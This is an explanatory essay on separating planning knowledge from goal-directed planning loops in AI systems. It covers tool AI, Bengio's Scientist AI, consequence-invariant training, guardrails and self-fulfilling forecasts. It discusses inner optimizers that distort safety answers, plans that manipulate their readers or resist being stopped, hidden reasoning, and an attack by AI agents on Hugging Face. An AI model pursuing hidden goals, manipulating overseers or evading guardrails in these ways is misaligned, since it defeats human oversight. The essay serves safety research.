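# Planning knowledge and planning loops in AI systems: which to remove for safety

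## What planning theory says and what a planning loop does

Planning theory is the body of results on choosing sequences of actions. It includes decision theory, the mathematics of Markov decision processes, optimal control, and the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A large language model can hold much of this theory, meaning that it can state a theorem, explain the proof and apply the result to a user's question. None of this requires the model to produce its outputs by *search*, which here means a computation that generates candidate actions or plans, predicts their results and compares them by a goal. A *planning loop* is a process that repeatedly observes, searches and acts.

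Researchers who worry about AI systems pursuing unintended goals disagree about what to do with this distinction. One proposal is to remove the goal-directed loop and keep the knowledge. Another is to keep a planner but limit how far ahead it looks and what it can access. A third option is to target the planning knowledge itself. Some people expect every such separation to fail eventually. Who is right depends largely on whether trained networks learn to plan without being given a search routine, how easily planning knowledge becomes planning, and whether limits on tools, horizons and access hold in practice.

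### A problem small enough to solve by hand

Suppose an agent has a fixed number of steps. At each step it can either work, which produces 1 unit, or gather resources, which produces nothing. After three steps of gathering, it is fully equipped, and each later step of work produces 2 units.

Such a problem is usually written as a Markov decision process. Its *states* are the possible situations, each described fully enough to determine what can happen next. Here the state is just the number of gathering steps completed, from 0 to 3. The *actions* are work and gather. A transition rule gives the next state for each state and action. Gathering raises the count by one until it reaches three, and working leaves it unchanged. In general the rule gives probabilities, but this problem involves no chance. The *reward* is the payment at each step. The *horizon* is how far ahead consequences count,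 which here is the number of steps. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) use "planning" specifically to mean computing the best policy from a complete description of the transition rule and the rewards.

One could simply list every sequence of actions and add up the payments. Five steps allow 32 sequences and ten steps allow 1,024, and the count doubles with each further step. Backward induction avoids the list by starting at the end. Write $V_n(s)$ for the best total that an agent in state $s$ can still collect with $n$ steps left. Then

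$$V_n(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + V_{n-1}(s') \,\right], \qquad V_0(s) = 0,$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the state that the action leads to. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, in its simplest form. In words: the value of a situation is the best available sum of what an action pays now and what the resulting situation is worth. The method is older than the name. Ernst Zermelo used it in 1913 to prove that chess has optimal strategies, as *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) recounts.

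Each step of work yields 1, or 2 with full equipment. With one step left, gathering is pointless. With two steps left, gathering can match working only if the agent has already done two of its three gathering steps. It then gets 2 either by working twice or by finishing the gathering and working once. With three steps left, the same agent does better to finish gathering (0 now and 4 later) than to work (1 now and 2 later).

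With five steps left, an agent that has gathered nothing does better to work than to gather. Working yields 1 now and leaves four steps worth 4, for a total of 5. Gathering yields 0 now and leaves four steps that, with one gathering step done, are also worth 4, for a total of 4. If we extend the recursion to ten steps, gathering first is better. Three steps of gathering and seven of equipped work yield 14, while ten steps of plain work yield 10. Working for one step and then switching to the best plan yields 13.

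| Steps left | Nothing gathered | One step gathered | Two steps gathered | Fully equipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, work | 1, work | 1, work | 2, work |
| 2 | 2, work | 2, work | 2, tie | 4, work |
| 3 | 3, work | 3, work | 4, gather | 6, work |
| 4 | 4, work | 4, tie | 6, gather | 8, work |
| 5 | 5, work | 6, gather | 8, gather | 10, work |
| 6 | 6, tie | 8, gather | 10, gather | 12, work |
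| 7 | 8, gather | 10, gather | 12, gather | 14, work |
| 8 | 10, gather | 12, gather | 14, gather | 16, work |
| 9 | 12, gather | 14, gather | 16, gather | 18, work |
| 10 | 14, gather | 16, gather | 18, gather | 20, work |

Each cell holds the best remaining total and the action that achieves it. Filling the table takes forty small comparisons instead of a search through a thousand sequences. The right action depends on the time left as well as the state: an agent that has completed one gathering step should abandon the project with three steps left but continue it with five. The reward function has no term for resources, so gathering appears in the best plan, once the horizon exceeds six steps, only because it raises later reward.

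Many problems have no last step to start from. The usual fix is a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. The Bellman equation then becomes $V(s) = \max_a [\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,]$, with the same function on both sides. Chen and colleagues call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon because it sets how far ahead rewards still matter. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is ten steps. Working forever is then worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and gathering first is worth $0.9^3 \times 20$, or about 14.6, so the answer is similar to the one for ten steps.

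To find such values, a program can start from a guess of zero everywhere and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, a procedure called value iteration. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. For the gathering problem at $\gamma = 0.9$, Chen and colleagues' bound works out to about 53 sweeps for an accuracy of 0.1. Sweep number $k$ produces the best discounted total for a run of $k$ steps, so the sweeps amount to backward induction from an end that moves one step further away each time.

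### Four artefacts from one method

A textbook chapter can explain backward induction with the equation, the argument for why it works and perhaps the gathering problem as an exercise. A reader still has to do the calculations to fill in the table.

It can also exist as a solver, a program of about a dozen lines that takes the rules of a problem and a number of steps, fills in the table, prints it and halts. This is search by the definition above, because for every cell the program generates the two candidate actions, predicts the state each leads to and compares the totals. The goal is part of the input, given as a column of rewards, and the solver doesn't keep it after the run. If the next user enters a different problem with the opposite rewards, the solver will process it in the same way.

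Somebody can load the printed table's forty entries into a device that checks the state and the clock, looks up the entry and performs the action. The device does no search while it runs, but its behaviour still looks planned, because it spends three steps earning nothing for the sake of the other seven. It can also recover from interference. If someone confiscates everything after two gathering steps, the device is back at zero with eight steps left. The entry for that situation is "gather", so it starts over and collects 10. An observer could easily take the device for a planner, but the planning happened earlier, when the solver worked out an action for every situation in its model, including setbacks.

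The last of the four is a replanner, which observes the state, runs a new search on its current model of the world, takes the first action of the best plan, and observes again. Engineers call this receding-horizon control, and Murphy (2024) classifies it as decision-time planning in *Reinforcement Learning*. The replanner and the stored table act identically as long as the model is right and both count down to the same final step. They act differently when the world departs from the model. Suppose that after two gathering steps, with eight steps left, a notice arrives that full equipment will yield only half a unit per step. The replanner updates its model, calculates that plain work is worth 8 and finishing the project is worth 3.5, and switches to plain work. The device with the stored table finishes gathering and ends with 3.5.

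*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if it were aware that its decisions influenced the world in a different way. The replanner meets this definition and the stored table does not, but the table is not necessarily safe. *Goal-directedness*, the property of selecting outputs because of their expected outcomes, belongs to the solver that chose the table's entries, and the entries carry the result of that selection into every situation the solver covered. A harmful plan is still harmful when it is executed from a lookup table. However, the table cannot find a new route to the same end if somebody blocks the old one in a way that the solver's model left out.

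### Theory, search and action apart

Something can contain planning theory, run a search or act on the world without doing the other two. A textbook chapter on planning, for example, contains the theory but doesn't search or act.

A route finder searches by generating candidate paths through a road network, predicting the travel time of each and returning the fastest. It needs a map, which is a model of what leads where, but it contains no statement of decision theory and cannot steer a car. Its *environment access*, meaning the channels through which a system can observe and change the world, is limited to receiving a typed destination and displaying a list of turns. But when a driver follows the directions, misses an exit, receives a new route and follows it, the driver and the software together complete a planning loop in which the driver carries out the actions.

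A thermostat measures the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and measures again. This is a loop but not a planning loop, because the thermostat doesn't compare predicted results. Miehling and colleagues list its outcome model and its adaptation as "none", and for those reasons they don't count it as an agent. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, instead places it at the bottom of a scale of agency, and describes a test that shows what it lacks. In the test, the thermostat's output is connected to an air conditioner instead of the heater. When the room cools below the set point, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which cools the room further, so the thermostat keeps it running. The two papers describe the thermostat's behavior the same way and differ only over the word "agency".

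The separation has a limit on one side, because robust competence requires knowledge of some kind. Levine reports a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showing that if an agent responds nearly optimally to every one of a wide family of changes in its environment, its responses contain enough information for an outsider to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment. The theorem guarantees knowledge of the particular environment, such as which lever does what, but not knowledge of planning theory. It assumes a simple setting in which the decision does not alter the variables that determine its payoff, and it leaves open how, or whether, the system represents the model internally. A system could meet the theorem's conditions without being able to state the Bellman equation, just as the route finder has a map but no knowledge of planning theory.

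### Knowing that and knowing how

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) distinguished knowing facts from knowing how to do things, a distinction that seems to fit this case well. He argued that no amount of factual knowledge adds up to knowing how. His example is a chess player who memorizes every rule and tactical maxim that a better player can offer, recites them correctly on demand, and still plays stupidly. Another maxim about when to apply the others would not help him, because applying it also takes skill, as would applying any further maxim.

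The example fits a language model that explains backward induction fluently and then plays the gathering problem badly. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that language models systematically have one kind of knowledge without the other, and that users should not treat a fluent explanation as evidence of competence. Likewise, a poor explanation of planning does not show that a model can't plan.

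In other respects the fit is bad. Unlike Ryle's foolish player, who cannot carry out the maxims he recites, a computer can execute a text. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) notes that an algorithm is know-how in written form, and that the machine that reads it also carries it out. Ryle thought that adding more sentences could not close the gap between reciting and doing, but for software an interpreter may be enough to close it. If a model can write out the dozen lines of the solver and has some way to run them, it can use what it can recite.

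A planning loop is also different from what Ryle meant by knowing how. He rejected the idea that intelligent action requires a prior mental act of considering what to do. His good chess player follows tactical principles without thinking of them and "just plays according to them". A system that runs an explicit search before every move is closer to the picture he rejected, and his skilled player is closer to the stored table. He would probably still have compared a bare lookup table to the circus seal, which he considered drilled but not trained. A loop is also an activity, whereas knowing how is an ability, which a chess master keeps even while asleep. Stopping a planning loop may therefore leave the ability to plan intact.

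Philosophers disagree about the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, traces the current debate to a 2001 paper in which Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the view that Ryle opposed, and describes a range of later positions on both sides. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, objects that many participants misread Ryle, who used the two expressions in a technical sense and did not mean them as names for two kinds of mental state. Ryle's argument likewise does not imply that a neural network stores facts about planning and the skill of planning in separate places, where an engineer could delete either and keep the other.

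### Where a loop can sit

The loop in the replanner is a visible piece of code, but in a modern AI system it may be somewhere else, or in several places at once. What removing it would involve depends on where it is.

The search part of a planning loop can happen inside a single pass through a neural network. The network turns an input into an output through a series of numerical operations, and some of these could amount to forming candidate plans and comparing them. Observing and acting happen outside the pass, when something feeds the network its next input and carries out its output. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) offers a test for planning that doesn't require an explicit model of the world: a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The paper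 reports that a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban passes. Planning inside the network, or *internal planning*, leaves no trace that a person could find by reading what the system writes.

The search can also take place in written reasoning. Before its final answer, a language model can write down an option, a prediction of what would follow, an objection and a revised option, with each new line depending on the lines before. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning and that corrects itself partway through its own text. People can read this kind of search if the text reflects the computation behind it. Levine notes that the researchers who investigated an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 relied on transcripts of the agents' reasoning. He adds that newer models are increasingly able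 to reason without writing anything down, which would move the search back into the network.

The *scaffold* is ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly and passes its outputs to tools or back to the model. The model may treat each call as an isolated question, such as what a sensible next step would be. The system persists because a few lines of code keep calling the model with a prompt that contains the goal. An engineer can delete those lines in a minute, and another can rewrite them just as quickly. Miehling and colleagues describe such systems as nested loops, in which each agent acts, senses and adapts, and this cycle feeds others between the agent and its user, between agents, and between the agents and the environment. They argue that the whole can have capabilities that no component has. If so, a developer who tests only the model can miss a planning loop that exists only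 in the assembled system.

Finally, the loop can be in the training process. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes decision-time planning, which uses a model of the world to choose actions while the agent acts, from background planning, which uses the model to improve the agent between interactions with the world. Background planning can produce a plain policy that runs no search in use, like the stored table. Much reinforcement learning skips the world model and adjusts the network according to the rewards its actions earned. This falls outside the definition of search because it selects behaviour by measured consequences rather than predicted ones, but it can likewise produce behaviour that exists because of what it brought about. It is harder to say which goal that behaviour serves. Levine points out that reinforcement learning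 encodes an objective explicitly in the reward, but that trained systems often do not adopt the reward as their own objective, especially when conditions in use differ from those in training.

### What makes a loop open-ended

A planning loop is *open-ended* if it has no fixed stopping point, no fixed horizon or no fixed list of permitted means. People tend to treat these conditions as the same, but the gathering problem shows that a loop can meet one without meeting the others.

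If the replanner runs indefinitely but looks only five steps ahead each time, it still behaves like a short-horizon planner. At the first step it compares the 5 units it would earn by working with the 4 it would earn by gathering first, so it works. It makes the same comparison and the same choice at every later step. After 1,000 steps it has earned 1,000 units, whereas gathering at the start would have earned it 1,994. Conversely, a solver asked for the best plan over 10,000 steps looks very far ahead but halts once it has printed its answer.

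The list of available actions also matters. In a textbook problem, somebody writes down a finite set of actions, here work and gathering, and the search can only combine those. If we add an action that uses one step and lengthens the run by ten, it is worth 18 units to a fully equipped agent: the reward for ten extra steps minus the reward for the step it uses. Backward induction will then select that action whenever it is available. This follows from the reward for work and the action's presence on the list, even though nobody rewarded the agent for running longer.

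A designer can't usefully list the permitted actions of a system that can write and run programs, send messages and open accounts, because one permitted action, "run this code", includes an enormous number of others. The designer can still limit the number of steps and the discount factor, since those are numbers in a program. To limit the means, the designer has to control which networks the system can reach, which files it can change and which people read what it writes.

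## The case for keeping the knowledge and removing the goal-directed loop

An early version of this proposal appears in Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticizing the Singularity Institute, which hoped to build a very powerful agent with safe goals. One of his objections, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), was that the institute had neglected a safer kind of system. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

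Karnofsky contrasted software that works as a tool with software that works as an agent. Both calculate from given data which action would maximize some quantity P. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it in a form a person can follow, along with its likely intermediate results and other high-scoring options.

The tool still runs a search, as the solver for the gathering problem does before it prints its table. Karnofsky removed the execution step and any goal that persists after the question is answered. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute therefore classed the tool among "planning Oracles" in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012).

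As Karnofsky himself noted, the proposal works only if programmers can separate the calculation from the execution. They usually could in the software of 2012. He suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring options before acting. He also accepted that some routes to advanced AI, such as a black-box copy of a human mind, might rule out a tool mode. A large neural network poses a similar problem, because no line of its code marks where the scoring ends.

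Even when the two steps are separated, somebody has to understand the report. *Tools versus agents* (Stuart Armstrong, 2012) points out that a powerful tool's best plan may be a long series of computer commands, emails and research grants, which readers could judge only through the tool's own summary. If the programmers define a good summary as one that people will later agree with, a plan that ends by altering those people's minds scores well. Armstrong also observed that a plan works only if people see it through, so a search for effective plans will favour plans that nobody wants to stop. This can happen without any motive to persuade, because persuasiveness helps a plan score highly on P.

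### The Scientist AI

The stronger proposal also drops P. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI, a system that estimates what is true and doesn't recommend actions to maximize any objective. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and its other part uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. In a summary of his interview with Yoshua Bengio, Robert Wiblin compares Scientist AI to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

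Bengio and colleagues want to avoid agents because developers don't know how to specify a goal without loopholes, and because a system can learn a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. They also argue that self-preservation and power are useful for almost any goal, much as equipment was for work in the gathering problem. A model that learns to write as people do may also pick up human drives, which are another possible source of unwanted goals.

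In the Scientist AI proposal, agency requires intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence includes both knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system, or roughly its environment access. On this view, removing any one of the three is enough to prevent dangerous agency. A developer could limit intelligence by building a system that knows only one field, or limit affordances by restricting what the system can do. Scientist AI instead keeps the intelligence and removes the goal-directedness.

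The claim that removing one pillar is enough for safety is most convincing at the extremes. A system with no outputs can't harm anyone, whatever its goals, but it is also useless. A predictor that people consult has at least one affordance, its answers, and if it serves as a safety check, those answers decide what other systems may do. If the predictor is also highly intelligent, safety depends on the absence of goal-directedness, which is the hardest pillar to inspect. A developer can read a list of a system's tools and test its knowledge, but no comparable procedure shows that a network isn't choosing its outputs for their effects.

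In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap with an argument about training. Most of them work at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit. Its announcement of the paper (LawZero, 2026) describes the system as a scientist that reports its best explanations.

### Recording who said what

In ordinary pretraining, a language model learns to continue text, so it learns what people tend to write. For the Scientist AI, a program first sorts every record in the data into one of two kinds. *Factual observations* are direct measurements, program outputs, and proven statements. Almost everything else is a *communication act*, a record that a certain source made a certain claim at a certain time. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society FAQ from 2025, which shows that the society published a claim about the Earth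 accelerating upwards. The claim is treated only as a hypothesis, and the rest of the data make it very improbable.

In an example with invented numbers, a bridge is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An inspector calls a safe bridge safe 90% of the time and an unsafe bridge safe 20% of the time. If the inspector calls this one safe, the probability that it is safe rises from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. The owner's press office would call the bridge safe 95% of the time in either case, so its statement doesn't change that probability. A hundred press releases would make "the bridge is safe" very likely to appear in text about the bridge, but the probability that it is true would still be 82%.

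To make the predictor learn from claims in this way, the design adds a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might account for a record. When the record is "A wrote X", the Explainer must propose "X is true" as a possible cause. The predictor assigns that statement a probability, and training adjusts the probability according to how well the statement helps explain the record. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to provide most of the explanations, because a single fact about a compound can account for many measurements, textbook passages and disputes, but they present this as an assumption for engineers to test. They also set requirements for the sorting program but don't supply an algorithm.

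The target of training is the Bayesian posterior. It starts from a prior $P_0$, which gives more weight to shorter theories of how the world works, and conditions on the dataset $D_n$ of $n$ records:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

Here $y$ is the statement in question and $x$ is the context. Exact calculation is infeasible, so a predictor $Q$ approximates it, either directly or by averaging over several sets of statements from the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues call $Q$ honest if its answers are calibrated and don't depend on the effects they would have. Such a predictor can still be wrong because of missing data, limited computation or a poor prior.

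### Training without regard to effects

*Consequence-invariant training* is meant to keep goals out of $Q$. Developers may score $Q$ by how closely it matches the posterior for a fixed dataset, but no update to $Q$, and no choice between versions of it, may depend on the effects of its published answers. The training questions can still concern the future, including the effects of $Q$'s own answers. If developers later observe those effects, they can add them to the dataset as ordinary records for another training run.

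A rule about training is necessary because a system can contain the results of a search without running one, as the stored table from the gathering problem does. Reinforcement learning on published answers would put such results into a predictor, just as the solver put them into the table, since it would keep answers because of what they led to.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let $\sigma$ be any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as one that swaps heads and tails in every future coin toss. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

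$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

for every such $\sigma$. In words, it has to treat two futures alike if the prior gives no reason to distinguish them. The exact posterior has this property. A half-trained $Q$ usually lacks it because its errors are lopsided, so the requirement applies to the objective and the training updates instead.

The main example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The predictor publishes a probability that the next step will be to the right, and any value it publishes between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true probability. It could publish 3/4 whenever the marker is below +5 and 1/4 whenever it is above. The marker would then drift to +5 and stay nearby, and every forecast would be perfectly calibrated, so a predictor can be accurate and still steer. Consequence-invariance rules out this strategy because the mirror symmetry between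 left and right requires the forecast at −1 to equal one minus the forecast at +1, and the steering predictor publishes 3/4 at both.

However, the same condition permits a forecaster that steers the marker towards 0, because that strategy is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point this out and add that the strength of the protection depends on how many symmetries the query language can express. They call this caveat critical but don't analyse it. Outside simple cases, a valid reshuffling has to preserve the logic of the entire world, and it isn't clear how many useful ones exist for events such as an election or a bankruptcy. The formal condition is also hard to check from a predictor's behaviour, and its exact relationship to the plain rule about training signals remains open.

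The plain rule applies to the organization's decisions as much as to the training algorithm. If a company withdraws one version of a predictor because its answers drove customers away, and develops the version that kept them, it has selected a predictor by the consequences of its answers, even though nothing in the training code refers to customers.

### Forecasting a planner without being one

Suppose that $Q$ has to predict whether the agent in the gathering problem will gather on its first step. The records show that the agent plans well, but not how many steps it has. To use invented numbers again, there is a 30% chance that it has five steps and a 70% chance that it has ten. A five-step planner works first and a ten-step planner gathers first, so $Q$ should give a probability of 70%. $Q$ needs the result of backward induction for each case, and it may have to carry out the recursion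 itself. If it does, the predictor will be searching over the agent's actions and comparing them by the agent's rewards.

$Q$ uses the result of that search to predict what the agent will do, but it doesn't choose its own answer in the same way. Suppose that a supplier will deliver free equipment if $Q$'s forecast is 90% or higher, and that the equipment would raise the agent's output. A planner trying to raise output would publish 90%, but $Q$ publishes 70% because its training didn't rank answers by the output that followed them. If a user asks what would happen after an announcement of 90%, $Q$ can predict the delivery and the higher output.

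The Scientist AI therefore contains planning theory and possibly search, but its design aims to disconnect the winner of a search from the choice of what $Q$ publishes. An engineer who found planning computations inside $Q$ couldn't conclude from this alone that $Q$ was pursuing a goal, since a good model of a planner might look the same. A user can also ask which first step an ideal planner would take and then take it, which gives the user a plan even though $Q$ has only made a prediction.

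### Where the actions go

Some tasks require action, such as searching a database or running an experiment. Bengio and colleagues assign these to a scaffold, whose criteria people write down and audit. The predictor also serves as a *guardrail*, a check that blocks outputs or actions whose estimated risk is too high.

For the guardrail, designers specify a harmful event $H$. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries $Q$ for the probability of $H$ with and without the release. It withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds of $H$ by at least a threshold $\alpha$, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the probability of harm without release is 0.10%. The scaffold would withhold an answer that raises the probability to 0.30%, which adds 1.10 to the log-odds, but release one that raises it to 0.12%,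 which adds only 0.18.

Ten answers of the second kind could all pass the guardrail. If their effects on the log-odds add up, the probability of harm rises to about 0.62%, a larger increase than the one the guardrail blocked. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable releases could combine in this way, and they add a separate condition on the deployment as a whole. Anyone building such a system would have to check that this condition holds or assume it does.

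The guardrail is itself a small search over two actions, releasing the answer and withholding it. The system therefore still contains a goal-directed step, but an auditor can read its code, and its goal is explicit. This is harder to say of a trained component that decides which tools to call, which the design also permits. Bengio and colleagues want developers to define success for this component as better prediction. It would therefore act on a goal, although the goal concerns only the quality of answers.

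### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training never reaches the exact posterior, so the argument has to cover the imperfect predictors that it produces along the way. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than a chosen threshold $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with a system that never answers. They sort predictors into bands with similar training loss, which measures distance from the posterior. Their theorem then states that, at any point in training,

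$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's parameters are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that share within a band. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Loss band | Dangerous before training | Multiplied by training | Dangerous after training | Training runs ending here |
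|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 10 million | 5 | 5 in 10 million | 0% |
| Middle | 10 in 10 million | 20 | 200 in 10 million | 10% |
| Low | 4 in 10 million | 50 | 200 in 10 million | 90% |

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest value in the second column, one in a million, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest in the third, 50. The bound is their product, 1 in 20,000. It is higher than the actual probability in this example, 1 in 50,000, because it combines the worst share from one band with the worst multiplier from another. The proof uses the same averaging over bands, and Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once its main requirement is granted. They also say that neither quantity is directly computable in practice, so the argument depends on the reasons for thinking that both are small.

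For $R_{\text{shell}}$, the reason is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They work out an idealized case in which a predictor's errors form a direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, roughly one for each possible question, and all directions are equally common. A harmful plan depends on only $m$ of those dimensions. On average a fraction $m/d$ of the squared error falls there, and for any larger fraction $v$, the chance of reaching it is at most

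$$\exp\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(v \ln\frac{v}{m/d} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right)\right].$$

With invented values of $d$ = 10,000 and $m$ = 100, the fraction averages 1%, and the chance that it reaches 10% is below $10^{-313}$. They also use the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where harm to 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgments per user. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They call this a heuristic and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

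Assuming that errors are independent is unreliable here because neural networks reuse the same internal features for many questions. A network with a faulty representation of slow psychological harm might make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. If one predictor in a million within some loss band has such a fault, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at least one in a million, however small the product of the separate probabilities. Bengio and colleagues recognize that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors line up with common ways for predictors to vary, but they don't show that it holds in a real network.

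Formally, $C_{\text{bad}}$ only has to be finite, which is almost automatic with a finite number of bands, since no share can exceed 100%. In the example above, a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of one million would meet this requirement, but the bound would then be a probability of 1, which gives no reassurance. The argument for a small value is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. This removes a direct cause of concentration but leaves indirect ones. Among networks with equal loss, training reaches some kinds more easily than others, and those kinds could happen to be more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether the gradients and other quantities that steer training also predict which networks are dangerous.

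The theorem also relies on the posterior itself. It measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so a system that recommends a poison doesn't count as dangerous if nothing in the data suggests the poison is toxic. And if the exact posterior behind its guardrail would be dangerous, the networks closest to it could be dangerous too, and longer training would then increase the danger. A simpler result doesn't require $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small. With unlimited computation, $Q$ approaches the posterior, and the system is then as safe as the posterior behind the same guardrail. That result doesn't cover networks that stop short of the limit.

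Experiments could more easily refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare than support it. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones in narrow loss bands. Finding many would show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is not small. But even if a perfect test found none among 1,000 independently trained predictors, the dangerous share could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, 3,000 times the one in a million in the example.

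### Inner optimizers

An *inner optimizer* is a search process that training produces inside a network, with a goal that may differ from the training objective. If $Q$ contained one, $Q$ could answer almost every question accurately but distort the few answers that mattered to the optimizer's goal.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor matching the posterior on every question gives the same answers as the posterior, whatever mechanism produces them. If the match is inexact, an inner optimizer would have to cause a pattern of false safety judgments, and the bound covers such patterns regardless of their cause. They add that $Q$ keeps no memory between questions and that the Explainer would tend to expose agentic reasoning.

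The point about exact matches is sound, but it applies only at the limit. The bound isn't an independent defence, because it assumes that inner optimizers are rare among low-loss networks and that training doesn't favour them, which the objection disputes. An inner optimizer is also the clearest case of a single cause behind thousands of coordinated errors. Statelessness doesn't rule out such coordination. The stored table in the gathering problem has no memory, yet its entries work together over ten steps because one solver produced them all. Each query to the guardrail can also include the history that a coordinated response would need.

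The training penalty for a few strategic errors may also be small. If safety questions carry 1% of the training weight and $Q$ gets one in a thousand of them wrong, the errors affect 0.001% of the total weight. LawZero concludes from the paper that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That reasonably describes the target, but a trained predictor could be very accurate on average and still be wrong about exactly the questions a guardrail uses it to answer.

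The reply is stronger as a comparison with current practice. A predictor that forecasts planners has some use for planning machinery, and the Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied shows that a network can develop it. That network learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for using its plans to get results. Consequence-invariant training doesn't reward the further step of letting an internal plan determine the published answer. This is a reason to expect fewer goal-directed predictors, though it doesn't show how many fewer.

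An auditor may also be unable to see some of the risk. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model's answers to reflect what it internally represents as true. Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves this problem, since a network may hold information that it can't express in the Explainer's statements.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

A forecast can change the event it describes. One commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* worried in 2012 that a system built to make correct predictions would issue powerful self-fulfilling prophecies, with no regard for human values.

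Suppose a bank has a 3% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 20%. If the forecast is 20% or higher, depositors withdraw their money and the chance of failure is 99.9%. A published forecast of either 3% or 99.9% would be correct. The expected squared error is about 0.029 for the first and 0.001 for the second, because the outcome is more certain in a run. Developers who rewarded a system for the measured accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore be rewarding it for causing the run.

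In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the Scientist AI for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. For example, if depositors would stay calm without a forecast, it might put the chance of a bank run at 3%. This removes the incentive to cause a run through the forecast, but the forecast can be badly wrong once people hear it.

The 2026 design treats publication as an action whose effects $Q$ can predict. Bengio and colleagues write $do(\tilde{Q} = q)$ for the act of publishing the value $q$. The scaffold looks for a $q$ that remains $Q$'s prediction after taking account of its own publication:

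$$q = Q(y \mid x, do(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)).$$

The bank example has two solutions, 3% and 99.9%. The scaffold chooses between them by an explicit rule, such as preferring the one with the lower risk of harm, and publishes 3%. In other cases no solution exists. Suppose the authorities will prevent an otherwise certain flood only if the forecast puts its probability above 50%. Any forecast they receive will be wrong, because a high one leads them to prevent the flood and a low one doesn't. The scaffold can then publish an approximate answer or none.

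This addresses the original worry well, as long as developers keep the effects of publication out of training. $Q$ is then not trained to favor the run, and people choose between the two forecasts openly, by writing an explicit rule. But the rule also determines whether the run happens. That is manageable for one bank, where nearly everyone prefers the same outcome. A forecast that could decide a close election also has several self-consistent values, and writing a rule to select one would in effect be choosing the winner. The 2025 proposal would use a guardrail to withhold such forecasts.

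### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues limit their claim to hidden goals within the predictor. The claim doesn't cover people who use an honest predictor to do harm, for example by asking it which attack is most likely to succeed, or honest mistakes caused by insufficient data or computation. They leave open whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. Their analysis also assumes that nobody has designed the prior or selected the data to steer the system. It doesn't address hostile queries or instructions hidden in documents, although they think that recording untrusted text as something a source said offers some protection. The guarantee covers one predictor, and they don't know whether it extends to several that interact.

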